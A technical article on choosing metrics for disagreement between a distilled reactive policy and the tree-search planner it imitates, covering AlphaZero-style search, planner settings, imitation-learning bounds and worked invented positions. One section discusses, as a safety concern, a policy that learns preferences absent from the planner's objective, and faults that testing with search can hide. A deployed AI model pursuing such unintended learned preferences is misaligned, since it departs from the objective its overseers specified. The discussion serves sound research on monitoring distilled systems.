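# Choosing a metric for disagreement between a reactive policy and its planner

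## The policy, the planner and three ways to compare them

A reactive policy is a function, in practice a neural network, that maps the current state of a task to a probability for each available action. It does this in one pass, without simulation. A planner simulates the consequences of several actions before choosing one, which takes far more computation but usually gives better choices. Engineers often distill the planner into the policy, which means they run the planner on many states, record its choices, and train the network to reproduce them. The copy is rarely perfect, so anyone who wants to run the policy in place of the planner needs a measure of how far the two differ in a given state, and a rule for when the difference calls for escalation, such as falling back on the planner's action or asking a person.

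The modern form of the arrangement dates from 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, treated a tree search as an "expert" and a network as its "apprentice", and tested them on the board game Hex. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used much the same loop to train AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Most of the evidence still comes from board games, though *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) applies distilled tree search to robots that rearrange objects.

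### How the network guides the search

AlphaZero's network takes a state s and returns a policy prior P, which assigns a probability to each action, and a value v, which estimates the expected outcome from that state. The planner is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures from the current state, the root. For each action in the tree, the search stores the visit count n, the total W of the values passed back through that action, their mean Q = W/n, and the prior P (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023, *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*).

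One simulation starts at the root and takes whichever action has the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of visits to the state so far and c is a constant. The simulation moves to the resulting state and applies the same rule there, repeating this until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new state, and the search adds it to the tree along with its priors. The search then works back up the path, adding one to each action's visit count and v to its total value. In a two-player game, the value switches to the other player's perspective at each step, since what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the game has ended, the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

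Q is high for actions that have worked out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, large for an action with a high prior and few visits, and smaller with each visit the action receives. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts. In KataGo, an open-source Go program, Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets it to 1.1, while Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses 1.5. AlphaZero lets it grow slowly with the number of visits, following the formula log((1 + N + c_base)/c_base) + c_init that appears in *Diversifying AI* (2023). (An action with no visits has no Q yet. Both Wu and Braun start it from a figure somewhat below the value of the parent state.)

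Wu notes that under this rule, if every action had the same value, the visits would end up roughly proportional to the prior. So the search begins close to the policy's prior, and only differences in value pull it away. In Braun's chess example, the network may put a high probability on a move that wins a pawn. A few simulations then run into a dangerous reply, the move's Q drops, and later simulations go to a safer alternative.

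The visit distribution is the share of visits that each root action has received when the simulation budget runs out. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and sampled its moves in proportion to their visits, which kept the games varied. In matches, it played the most-visited move.

### Training the policy on the visits

The visit distribution is also the lesson for the network. Silver and colleagues train policy and value together by minimising

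loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) + a penalty on large weights

where z is the final result of the game and π is the visit distribution. The squared term teaches the network to predict results. The sum is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the policy prior matches the visits exactly. It differs from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, only by the entropy of π, and training the network on a recorded search cannot change that. In other words, the second of the metrics below is the quantity that distillation itself pushes down.

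The new network then guides the next round of searches, making them stronger and giving the policy something new to imitate. Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes the policy as learning to bypass the compute-intensive search while its target keeps changing. A snapshot of the policy from any point in training will therefore lag behind the planner that uses it.

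### Why the two come apart

The policy and the planner can differ greatly in playing strength. Braun's network, with 6.32 million parameters, rated 1,658 Elo when it played its most probable moves directly and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. (Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 0.91 per game.) *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings for AlphaZero's policy of 1,777 alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations, and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same design, of 2,292 and 2,858. Not all of these gaps are due to a failure of distillation, since Braun's policy learned from searches of 300 to 800 visits, which are far weaker than a search of 100,000.

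Still, some of the gap does come from distillation, and one cause is the network's limited capacity. A network performs a fixed amount of computation per pass, however hard the position is, while a search can continue for as long as its compute budget allows. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict the move values computed by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and let them play without search. Networks of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters reached 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299 Elo in their tournament, against 2,711 for the Stockfish setting that supplied the training values. The last doubling in size added about 40 points. They concluded that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach", and suggested that better architectures or training might help more than scale.

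Unfamiliar states are another cause. The training positions come from the planner's games, but a policy playing alone makes different moves and reaches positions it wasn't trained on. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons why a policy trained to imitate a search is poorly suited to playing without one. Unfamiliar positions can also weaken the planner. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes networks that assign almost no prior probability to sharp refutations that were rare in self-play. The search multiplies its exploration bonus by that prior, so it rarely tries these moves either, and the policy and the planner may agree on a mistake.

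The other mismatch that Miłosz and colleagues name is that visit counts, the policy's training target, are only a noisy stand-in for the move most likely to win. Some of the noise is deliberate. AlphaZero-style training perturbs the prior at the root so that the search tries unexpected moves. Most of those moves are bad, but their visits still go into the training target. KataGo subtracts the surplus visits before training for this reason. Even with a clean target, the policy would still have some error when training stopped.

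A gap between policy and planner is not inevitable. Anthony and his co-authors started with 100,000 positions of 9×9 Hex and added three batches of the same size, drawn from the apprentice network's own play. Their final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. But that search used no network, and the board was small.

### Why one would watch for it

Lost playing strength is reason enough to measure the gap, but the policy may also differ from the planner in what its choices aim at. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from his work at the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortised optimisers. Direct optimisers compute the best response to each new situation against an explicit objective, while amortised ones learn a mapping from situations to past solutions. MCTS is his standard example of direct optimisation,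 and a distilled policy is amortised. In a new situation, he writes, an amortised policy is not explicitly optimising for reward but "just generalizing across 'what the policy would do'".

The planner has an explicit objective written in its code. The reactive policy has only regularities learned from the planner's choices, and a regularity that correlated with the objective throughout training can persist in states where that correlation breaks down. The policy may then have a preference, meaning a consistent tendency towards one kind of action, that is not in the planner's objective.

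Miłosz and colleagues discuss a 2025 finding by Sandmann and others about chess networks in the Leela family on puzzles with a single winning move. The middle layers often compute the winning move, but the final layer then ranks a safer, positional move above it. Intervening on the network's internal activations reversed this override for a majority of the suppressed wins. The training signal counts wins, draws and losses and has no term for safety, but caution may well be a good rule of thumb across all the training games, which would explain how the network learned such a preference. Sandmann's group studied a smaller network than Miłosz and colleagues did, but the larger network still ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

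Testing the whole system with search on may not reveal such faults. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, where they could check every legal position, and found that it played optimally even though the network's value predictions were sometimes badly wrong and contradicted its own policy. The search had compensated for the network's errors, so a policy that will be deployed without search has to be tested without it.

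A disagreement between policy and planner doesn't show which of them is at fault. Millidge argues that with enough computation a planner's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily from anything it did before, whereas an amortised system tends to stay near its training data and is probably safer overall. A commenter on Christiano's post had the contrary worry, and thought that making the distillation step safe was the hardest part of Christiano's proposal for building aligned systems out of such loops.

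### Three metrics and a tolerance

Top-action mismatch is a yes-or-no measure of whether the policy's most probable action differs from the action the planner chose. Prior-visit divergence is the KL divergence of the visit distribution π from the policy prior P, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/P(a)), in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Planner-estimated regret is the planner's value for its best action minus its value for the action the policy takes. If the policy samples its actions, the second value is the average of the planner's action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

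A difference between the policy and the planner is value-relevant if taking the policy's action instead of the planner's changes the expected outcome by more than a stated tolerance. If 0 stands for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win, a tolerance of 0.02 means accepting a loss of up to two points per hundred games played from that position. States in which the leading actions differ in expected outcome by less than the tolerance are near-ties, and it hardly matters which of those actions the policy picks.

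Hex experiments by Anthony and colleagues show why the distinction is needed. They trained one network on only the moves the search chose and another on the full distribution of its visits. The first failed to predict the search's move 47.0% of the time and the second 47.7%, yet the second was about 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. Their explanation is that a search splits its visits between moves of similar strength, so training on visits penalizes confusing those moves less and leaves the network freer to get the critical decisions right.

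### Three invented positions

The three positions below are small, invented examples that make the metrics easier to compare. Values run from 0 to 1, and the planner has a budget of about 800 simulations.

| Position | Action | Policy prior | Action value (Q) | Visit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.473 |
| A | a2 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.516 |
| A | a3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| B | b1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.111 |
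| B | b2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.883 |
| B | b3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| C | c1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.916 |
| C | c2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| C | c3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| C | c4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.024 |

Position A has two good actions of almost equal value and a bad one. In position B, as in Braun's pawn capture, the policy puts most of its prior probability on an action that looks poor once the search has examined the replies. In position C, the policy spreads its probability almost evenly over four actions, one of which is much better than the rest.

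The visit shares are roughly those the selection rule would converge to if the action values stayed fixed and c were about 1.4. Each simulation goes to the action with the highest score, which lowers that action's exploration bonus, so the scores level out over time. With 800 simulations, the bonus is about 0.05 times the prior divided by the visit share. The score for a1 is then 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.48/0.473, or 0.651, and the score for a2 is 0.61 + 0.05 × 0.42/0.516, also 0.651. The factor of 0.05 shrinks as the number of simulations grows, so a longer search would produce different visit shares from the same priors and values. In a real search the values change as visits accumulate, so this calculation is only an approximation.

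## Fixing the planner's answer before comparing

All three metrics compare the policy with the planner's answer, but a tree search produces several numbers, so someone has to choose which to use as the answer.

### Four possible answers

The usual choice is the most-visited action. One could also take the action with the highest value Q, or keep the whole visit distribution. A fourth option is an improved policy, a set of probabilities computed from the action values instead of the visits. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, define it as

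π′(a) ∝ P(a) · exp(σ · Q(a)), with σ = 50 + the largest visit count at the root

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The formula starts from the policy prior and shifts probability towards actions with higher values, more strongly as the search gets longer. (The 50 is their setting for board games, and a further constant multiplies σ in other domains.)

These outputs can disagree within a single search. In position A from the previous section, a1 has the higher prior and a2 has the slightly higher value. If the values stay fixed, the selection rule gives roughly the following.

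| Planner output | After 100 simulations | After 800 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Most-visited action | a1 | a2 |
| Highest-valued action | a2 | a2 |
| Visit shares of a1, a2, a3 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.03 | 0.47, 0.52, 0.01 |
| Improved policy for a1, a2, a3 | 0.30, 0.70, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 |

After 100 simulations the exploration bonus is still large enough for a1's higher prior to outweigh its slightly lower value. The visit count of a2 catches up with that of a1 at around 290 simulations. Whether a policy that plays a1 matches the planner therefore depends on which of the planner's outputs it is compared with and how long the search ran.

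The most-visited and highest-valued actions can also differ when the search discovers a good action late. The action's value jumps, but the search budget runs out before it becomes the most visited. Taking the highest-valued action instead is risky because an action with three visits may top the list by luck. According to the developer of p3achygo, an independently built Go program, the open-source program Leela Zero deals with this by choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its value minus a margin for uncertainty.

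The same developer argues that a training target built from values is less likely to concentrate on one of two nearly equal actions than a target built from visits. Whether this holds depends on the scale σ. In the table, the improved policy puts 99% of its probability on a2 after 800 simulations, while the visits remain almost evenly split.

For deciding when to escalate, it is sensible to use the action the system would take if it fell back on the planner. In AlphaZero-style programs, this is normally the most-visited action. A test of how well distillation worked should instead compare the policy with the distribution it was trained on, which may not be the raw visit distribution.

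### Settings to switch off or correct

Self-play searches use several methods to keep games varied, which can make the planner look further from the policy than it is. The best known is root noise. KataGo replaces a quarter of the root prior with a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which here puts most of its weight on a few moves. A draw that fell entirely on a3 in position A would raise that action's prior from 0.10 to 0.325 and its share of 800 visits from about 1% to nearly 4%. Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise can make a policy worse, since it would disturb even an optimal one. KataGo also flattens the root prior very slightly, with a softmax temperature of 1.03, so the comparison should use the network's own probabilities, not those stored in the tree.

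Programs commonly turn off the noise to play better. KataGo does this for the quick searches that it doesn't train on. Braun runs matches without noise and also lowers the exploration constant from 1.5 to 1.0. Records of Braun's self-play and match games therefore come from two differently configured planners.

Sampling temperature matters if the only record of the planner's choice is the move it played. A program that samples in proportion to visits would play a1 in position A 47% of the time, even though a2 has the most visits after 800 simulations. Two samples from that distribution would differ about half the time. The comparison should use the most-visited action, not the sampled one.

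Many programs also keep part of the search tree after each move. Braun's program keeps 60% of the visits in the relevant subtree, so the counts at a new root depend partly on the search from the previous position. Starting each measured search from an empty tree removes this dependence. It also helps to log retained visits separately. Braun could not reconstruct them when trying to audit completed searches, because the records held only final visit distributions.

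Parallel search also changes the planner's answer. To keep a GPU busy, a program can run several simulations at once, but it then chooses each path through the tree without the results of the others. In Braun's tests with 1,000 simulations, running sixteen at a time lowered playing strength by about 45 Elo, which was within the uncertainty of the matches. With 100 simulations, the drop was about 235 Elo. The measured planner should run with the same parallelism as the deployed one.

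Finally, the policy and the search may not be running the same network. Braun found a compiler fault that changed the network's predictions when the training system loaded new weights into the search engine, although the software reported success. On 516 positions, the KL divergence between the copy's move probabilities and the original network's was about 1.05 before a fix and about 0.0012 after it. Anyone comparing the original network with a search that used the faulty copy would have found a large gap even before any search. Comparing the two networks' raw outputs on a few hundred states is a quick check.

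### Forced playouts and how KataGo removes them

In informal tests, Wu noticed that a good move suggested by root noise might get a poor first evaluation, after which the search would never return to it. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of simulations, or playouts, to every root action that has received at least one:

n_forced = √(2 · P · N)

Here P is the prior after noise and N is the number of simulations so far. The program treats an action's selection score as infinite until the action has this many visits. Because of the square root, the forced visits to a bad move grow more slowly than the number of simulations, so their share shrinks towards zero.

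KataGo removes these surplus visits before training, in a step that Wu calls policy target pruning. It subtracts up to n_forced visits from each action except the most-visited one, stopping before the action's selection score would reach that of the most-visited action. The values stay fixed during the subtraction. KataGo then removes the remaining visit from any action left with only one.

In position A, without noise and with c at about 1.4 as before, n_forced for a3 after 800 simulations is √(2 × 0.10 × 800), or 12.6, so a3 receives at least 13 visits. The leader, a2, scores about 0.651. With 8 visits a3 would score about 0.64, and with 7 about 0.70, so pruning stops at 8, which is roughly what the ordinary selection rule would have given a3 on its own.

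If a forced move turns out well, its value and score rise, so pruning removes fewer of its visits or none. In Wu's example of a Go position, the network trained with forced playouts and pruning puts less probability on many bad moves near the edges of the board.

The simplest approach is to turn off forced playouts when measuring disagreement. If only training records are available, the pruned distribution is the one to compare with the policy, because using the unpruned visits would penalize the policy for not reproducing simulations that were deliberately removed from its training targets.

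### Why visits mean less in Gumbel search

Danihelka and colleagues' Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero need different treatment. (MuZero is a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of its environment instead of the known rules.) Ordinary search may never try some actions when it has few simulations, and the Gumbel algorithms address this weakness. Suppose three actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling from the policy gets an average value of 0.2, but a planner that simulates only the two most probable actions, once each, and picks the better one gets 0.

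Gumbel search adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's prior and keeps the actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling several different actions from the policy. The search then compares them by sequential halving, which gives each remaining action the same number of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats.

*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applies the method to chemical engineering, using 200 simulations per search. The search goes through four rounds with 16, 8, 4 and 2 actions, giving each remaining action 3, 6, 12 and 28 simulations respectively. Eight actions finish with 3 visits, four with 9, two with 21, and the last two with 49 each.

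These counts are the same in every state with at least 16 actions. The winner and runner-up both get 49 visits, whether the winner is far better or almost identical. So no single action is the most visited, and the divergence between the visits and the prior mostly reflects the schedule. *MiniZero* (2023), which compares these algorithms on Go, Othello and Atari games, adds that the search samples too few actions for its visits to serve as a training target.

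The planner's answer here is the action that survives the last round, which has the highest sum of random number, log prior and scaled value. If a metric needs a whole distribution, the natural choice is the improved policy π′, which Danihelka and colleagues also train the network to match. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) likewise uses sequential halving to allocate the root simulations, but derives the returned policy from the resulting values.

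### Values for actions the search never tried

The improved policy needs a value for every action, including those without a single visit. Danihelka and colleagues fill the gaps with one estimate for the whole state:

v_mix = (v + N · q) / (1 + N)

In this formula, v is the network's own value for the state, N is the number of simulations, and q is the average value of the visited actions, weighted by their priors. The values with the gaps filled this way are called completed Q-values. An unvisited action gets an about average value, so the search neither favors nor penalizes it. In experiments on 9×9 Go, this worked better than filling the gaps with v alone.

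That is reasonable for training but can distort a comparison. Suppose a search of position C visited only c1 and c2, whose values are 0.60 and 0.20. Their weighted average is 0.42, and after 200 simulations v_mix would be almost exactly that. The table would then show 0.42 for c3, although a search of c3 would have found 0.20. The regret of playing c3 would appear to be 0.18 instead of 0.40.

A log should mark which action values are filled in. If the value of the policy's own action is filled in, the planner should search that action before anyone calculates regret. Setting the Gumbel noise to zero also helps when the policy plays its most probable action, because the search then starts from the actions with the highest priors, which include that one. Danihelka and colleagues evaluated their Go players without the noise, and found that the players did no worse with it.

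### Some values are less certain than others

Even a value that comes from actual simulations may rest on very few of them. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the improved policy. Gumbel AlphaZero sets its scale σ from the largest visit count in the state and applies it to every action, so in the schedule above, an action with 3 visits gets the same scale as a finalist with 49. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the visit count, as in the classical theory of tree search, the value of the less-visited action has a standard error about four times as large.

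Oren and colleagues derive a rule that makes this distinction:

π′(a) ∝ P(a) · exp(A(a) / η(a)), with η(a) = β · (1 + s²(a)/τ²)

A(a) is the action's estimated advantage, its value minus the policy's average value, and s²(a) is the variance of the error in that estimate. β and τ are constants. An uncertain advantage has a larger η and moves the policy less, whether the advantage is positive or negative.

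Replacing the scale in Gumbel AlphaZero with this rule raised its strength on 9×9 Go by 107.8 Elo, averaged over five training runs. Completed Q-values give all unsearched actions the same number, so Oren and colleagues also added a network output that predicts a value for each action. This increased the lead to 277 Elo, partly because it made the standard version weaker.

Those figures come from players trained under different rules, so they aren't direct evidence of which search gives the better answer in a particular state. A more direct test held the networks fixed, and the new rule combined with the extra output played best of all the variants tested, at every search budget, in both 9×9 Go and chess. This is a good reason to store each action's visit count next to its value. However, the rule assumes that errors average out to zero, and more visits won't necessarily correct a network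 that consistently misjudges a type of position.

### How often the planner disagrees with itself

With all these settings fixed, the planner's answer still depends on the simulation budget. Braun compared searches of 600 and 10,000 visits by the same chess network and found that they chose the same best move in only 72.4% of positions. A policy that reproduced the longer search perfectly would therefore appear wrong in 27.6% of positions when compared with the shorter search.

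This self-disagreement is a noise floor for the comparison between policy and planner, but one can't simply subtract it. Suppose a policy differs from the 600-visit search in 35% of positions. If these include every position where the two searches differ, and the policy plays the longer search's move in each, it differs from the longer search in only 7.4%. If they include none of the positions where the searches differ, it differs from the longer search in 62.6%. Both cases are consistent with the same rates of disagreement between the policy and the 600-visit search and between the two searches, so the only way to find out is to compare the policy with the longer search directly.

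Braun gives no sample size for the 72.4%, and the figure will differ for another planner. It also doesn't mean that more than a quarter of the 600-visit choices were mistakes, since some were presumably near-ties. But the network did play better with longer searches. Against a fixed opponent, its average score per game rose from 0.318 with 200 visits to 0.580 with 600 and 0.748 with 1,600.

Checking whether one action has most of the visits in a single search may not reliably show whether a state is settled. Braun used this check to decide when to stop searching and found it unreliable. Positions with widely spread visits often gained little from more search, as did positions that were already decided. The largest gains came in contested positions where the visits were moderately concentrated. Repeating the search takes more compute but directly tests whether the state is settled.

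A search without noise gives the same result for every random seed if the game and the network are deterministic and simulations run one at a time. Agreement between seeds is then not evidence that the answer is right, and only changing the search budget can show that the planner's answer has not settled. Seeds matter when the deployed planner retains some randomness, for example from Gumbel sampling, a stochastic environment or the timing of parallel simulations.

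### A procedure for measuring the noise floor

The numbers below are suggestions, and a team can adapt them to its own budget.

1. Draw test states from episodes that the policy played on its own, taking only one or two from each episode so that they are close to independent. With self-disagreement near 28%, 400 states give a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and 2,000 states give about 2.
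2. Choose the planner output and write down every setting: simulation budget, exploration constant, parallelism, noise, forced playouts and tree reuse.
3. Search each state eight times at the deployment budget with different seeds. If the planner is deterministic, once is enough.
4. Search each state again with 4 times and 16 times the budget.
5. Apply each metric to pairs of searches, with one search standing in for the policy. For top actions, count how often the two differ. For visit distributions, compute the KL divergence after adding one visit to every action, so that no share is zero. For regret, take the longest search's value for its own best action and subtract its value for the shorter search's choice.
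6. Report these figures next to the policy's own, keeping the disagreement between seeds separate from the disagreement between budgets.
7. Mark a state as unsettled if fewer than seven of the eight repeated searches agree on an action, or if either longer search chooses a different one.

The eight repeats and two longer searches take 28 times as many simulations as a single search. With 2,000 states and a budget of 800 simulations for a single search, the test needs about 45 million simulations. Braun's eight-GPU machine ran at least 500,000 simulations a second while also training the network, and at that rate the test would take about a minute and a half.

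Unsettled states should stay in the results as a separate group. A mismatch in one of these states is weak evidence against the policy, because the planner might have given another answer with a different seed or a longer search. Some of these states will be near-ties like position A, where either answer is fine. In others, the longest search will show a large difference in value between the competing actions, and the planner's usual budget is too small for it to serve as a reference in those states.

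## Counting mismatched top actions

The mismatch rate is the share of test states in which the policy's most probable action differs from the planner's choice. The planner doesn't need to supply values, or even a distribution, so the same test works for a tree search, a conventional chess engine or a human expert. The test also needs no calibration of scale, because changing the softmax temperature of the network's output makes its probabilities more or less even without changing which action is most probable. The result is easy to interpret. A rate of 12% on 400 independent states means that the two actions differed in 48 of them, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

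With 800 simulations, positions A and B each count as one mismatch, although switching to the planner's action gains 0.01 in A and 0.30 in B. Position C counts as a match because the policy and planner both rank c1 first, but if the policy samples its actions, it will play one of the three bad actions 70% of the time.

### What a low mismatch rate guarantees

Distillation is a form of imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert, and theorists in that field have worked out how much a given mismatch rate can cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Their bound rests on two assumptions:

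- The policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε, averaged over the states that the policy itself reaches.
- In any of those states, taking one wrong action and then letting the expert finish the task adds at most u to the expected total cost.

The policy's expected cost is then at most u · T · ε higher than the expert's.

The proof uses a series of hybrids that follow the policy for the first t steps and the expert after that. The hybrid is the expert when t = 0 and the policy when t = T. Increasing t by one changes a single decision, in a state that the policy reached on its own. If the policy and the expert agree there, the cost stays the same, and if they disagree, it rises by at most u. There are T such changes, and the average chance of disagreement is ε.

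The bound depends on measuring ε in the policy's own states. If the test states come from the expert's episodes instead, the general guarantee weakens to T²ε, because one mistake can lead the policy into unfamiliar states where it makes more. Ross and colleagues cite an example, due to Kääriäinen, of a model that predicts a sequence and uses each output as the input for the next prediction. By the formula they give, a model that errs 1% of the time when its input is correct can make about 6.4 errors in 40 steps, not the 0.4 one might expect. Their training algorithm, DAgger, therefore runs the current policy, records what the expert would have done in the states it reaches, and adds these examples to the training data. (In one of their experiments, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planner.)

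Suppose the policy makes 40 moves in a game, scored as 1 for a loss and 0 for a win. A mismatch rate of 5% means two mismatches per game on average. If u is 0.01, these worsen the expected score by at most 0.02. If u is 0.30, they could worsen it by up to 0.60. If u is 1, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the score can worsen by at most 1. Chess is close to this last case because most positions offer at least one legal move that loses the game, and u has to cover every action, including those the policy would never play.

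The bound is tighter if u covers only the actions the policy takes. The most a policy could lose per game is then 0.02 if its mismatches all resemble position A and 0.60 if they all resemble position B, even though the mismatch rate is 5% in both cases. Counting mismatches doesn't measure their severity, which enters the bound only through u.

The size of u depends mostly on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. If it can recover within a few steps, u stays roughly constant however long the task is, but if one mistake can spoil everything that follows, u may grow in proportion to T.

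Ross and Bagnell, two of the same researchers, later criticised the reliance on agreement in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014). They imagine a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always goes straight, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drove off the cliff because of a single disagreement in 200 steps would have a mismatch rate of only 0.5%. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, tries out actions, observes the expert's total cost from that point on, and trains the policy to choose actions that keep this cost low.

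Agreeing with the expert can also be harmful. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, the expert takes a short road between two cliffs. The policy can't steer well enough to survive that road, but it could drive safely along a longer one. If the policy copies the expert at the fork, there is no mismatch in the state where it makes the fatal choice. Ross and Bagnell present this as a limitation of AggreVaTe, but it affects any state-by-state comparison between a weak policy and a much stronger planner.

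### Why many mismatches are cheap

Choosing the wrong action matters less in some states than in others. The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* uses it to explain why agents often play almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. Suppose there are two actions and the agent's estimate of each value is off by at most 0.02. The agent can choose the worse action only if the true gap is 0.04 or less, so a wrong choice loses at most 0.04 in value.

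Farahmand turns this into a bound by assuming that small gaps are rare. The probability that a state's gap is above zero but no larger than t must be at most c · t^ζ, for some constants c and ζ. If e is the largest error in the value estimates, the total performance loss is then at most proportional to e^(1+ζ). With ζ = 1, halving the error halves the bound on how often the agent picks a suboptimal action, but quarters the bound on performance loss. In a simulated problem with 500 states, the value error shrank as 0.95^k after k rounds of computation, while the performance loss shrank roughly as 0.95^(1.85k).

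So a policy can be much closer to optimal play than its mismatch rate suggests. But the proof covers only agents that choose between two actions by comparing value estimates. A distilled policy outputs action probabilities directly, and its mistakes need not fall where the gap is small. In position B, the gap is 0.30 and the policy still picks the wrong action. Farahmand thought that classification-based methods, which are closer to distillation, might behave similarly, but did not prove it.

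Experiments suggest that an agent can change its preferred actions very often without playing any worse. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied DoubleDQN and R2D2, two agents that learn Atari games by estimating action values and usually take the action with the highest estimate. On average, a single training update changed the network's top action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

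Late in training, when performance had levelled off, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states. One explanation is that many policies are equally good. For example, a player who has to go up and left can often make the two moves in either order. Small action gaps also seem to contribute, since a training method that widens the gaps substantially reduced these changes.

Schaul and colleagues concluded that most changes were not between equivalent actions. When they gave the agents all 18 Atari actions in every game, which creates duplicates in games that need fewer, the amount of churn barely changed. The pairs of actions that swapped places also didn't follow the known equivalences. Performance stayed stable, so the switches did little harm overall, but we can't tell from that which of them were harmless.

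In later work, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) treat churn as a problem to fix. They argue that an update that changes the network's values in states outside the training batch also changes which actions look best there. This biases the next update, so the errors can build on each other. Their method, CHAIN, penalizes changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch of states during training. It reduced churn and improved learning in several families of simulated tasks. This result conflicts somewhat with the Atari experiments, where churn helped the agents explore and removing some of it sometimes hurt performance. We can't infer much about a finished policy from either finding, because a finished policy no longer changes.

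Churn affects comparisons between successive versions of a policy. If two neighbouring checkpoints choose different actions in 5% of states, a change of one or two percentage points in their mismatch rate with the planner may mean very little. Distilled policies may churn less than the Atari agents did, because they learn by supervised training, and Schaul and colleagues found no large churn in a preliminary test of supervised learning on handwritten digits. Churn is easy to measure by comparing the last few checkpoints with each other on the same test states, which requires no search.

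### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

One could try to avoid harmless mismatches by testing only positions where the choice clearly matters. Chess puzzles come close to this, since most have a single winning move. Experiments by Miłosz and colleagues on chess networks that play without search show how this approach can fail.

The starting network, which the Leela project trained to imitate a search, solved 93.85% of 100,000 puzzles. The puzzles contain 231,739 positions in which the solver has to move, and the network chose the wrong move in 6,840 of them (about 3%).

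The researchers then fine-tuned copies of this network in several ways. Most copies learned from self-play, but one, a control, learned only from puzzle solutions. The control's accuracy rose to 96.80% on unseen puzzles and from 60.0% to 68.0% on the hardest ones, by far the largest tactical gains in the study. Yet it won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original network and lost 730, and its rating fell by about 260 Elo.

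Puzzle accuracy and playing strength also diverged among the copies trained by self-play, though less sharply. The copy with the highest puzzle accuracy, 94.90%, was no stronger than the original. It was trained with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many moves. Another copy, trained with a much larger bonus, answered 83.1% of a smaller puzzle set correctly but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

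Miłosz and colleagues attribute the control's collapse to its training positions. Most positions in a game would never be published as puzzles, and training on puzzles alone can damage play in them. Best-move accuracy on selected positions measures skill in that kind of position and can move in the opposite direction from overall strength, even when nearly every error in the test is serious. The study didn't measure how often the control disagreed with a planner in its own games, so we can't say whether an ordinary mismatch rate would have revealed the damage, though it would have included the quieter positions.

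### Three repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to accept any action whose value is within a tolerance of the best action's value. With a tolerance of 0.02, position A no longer counts as a mismatch, but position B still does. The puzzle study similarly gave credit for any winning move when there were several.

Adding a tolerance means the metric needs values for at least the planner's best action and the policy's choice, and those values may be wrong. A tolerance also lets small losses accumulate. A policy that gave up 0.02 on each of 40 moves could lose as much as 0.80 per game and still have a mismatch rate of zero. The cutoff is also abrupt, so a loss of 0.019 is ignored while a loss of 0.021 counts as much as a loss of 0.30.

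Top-k agreement needs no values. It accepts a state if the planner's action is among the policy's k most probable. With k = 2 it accepts position A, but it also accepts position B, where the policy plays the bad action and ranks the planner's second. On the puzzles, top-2 agreement would have accepted 71% of the network's 6,840 wrong moves, and top-5 agreement all but 186. A small gap in probability between two moves does not mean a small difference in value either. Among the errors that self-play training later corrected, the wrong move had led the solution by a median of only 6.5 percentage points.

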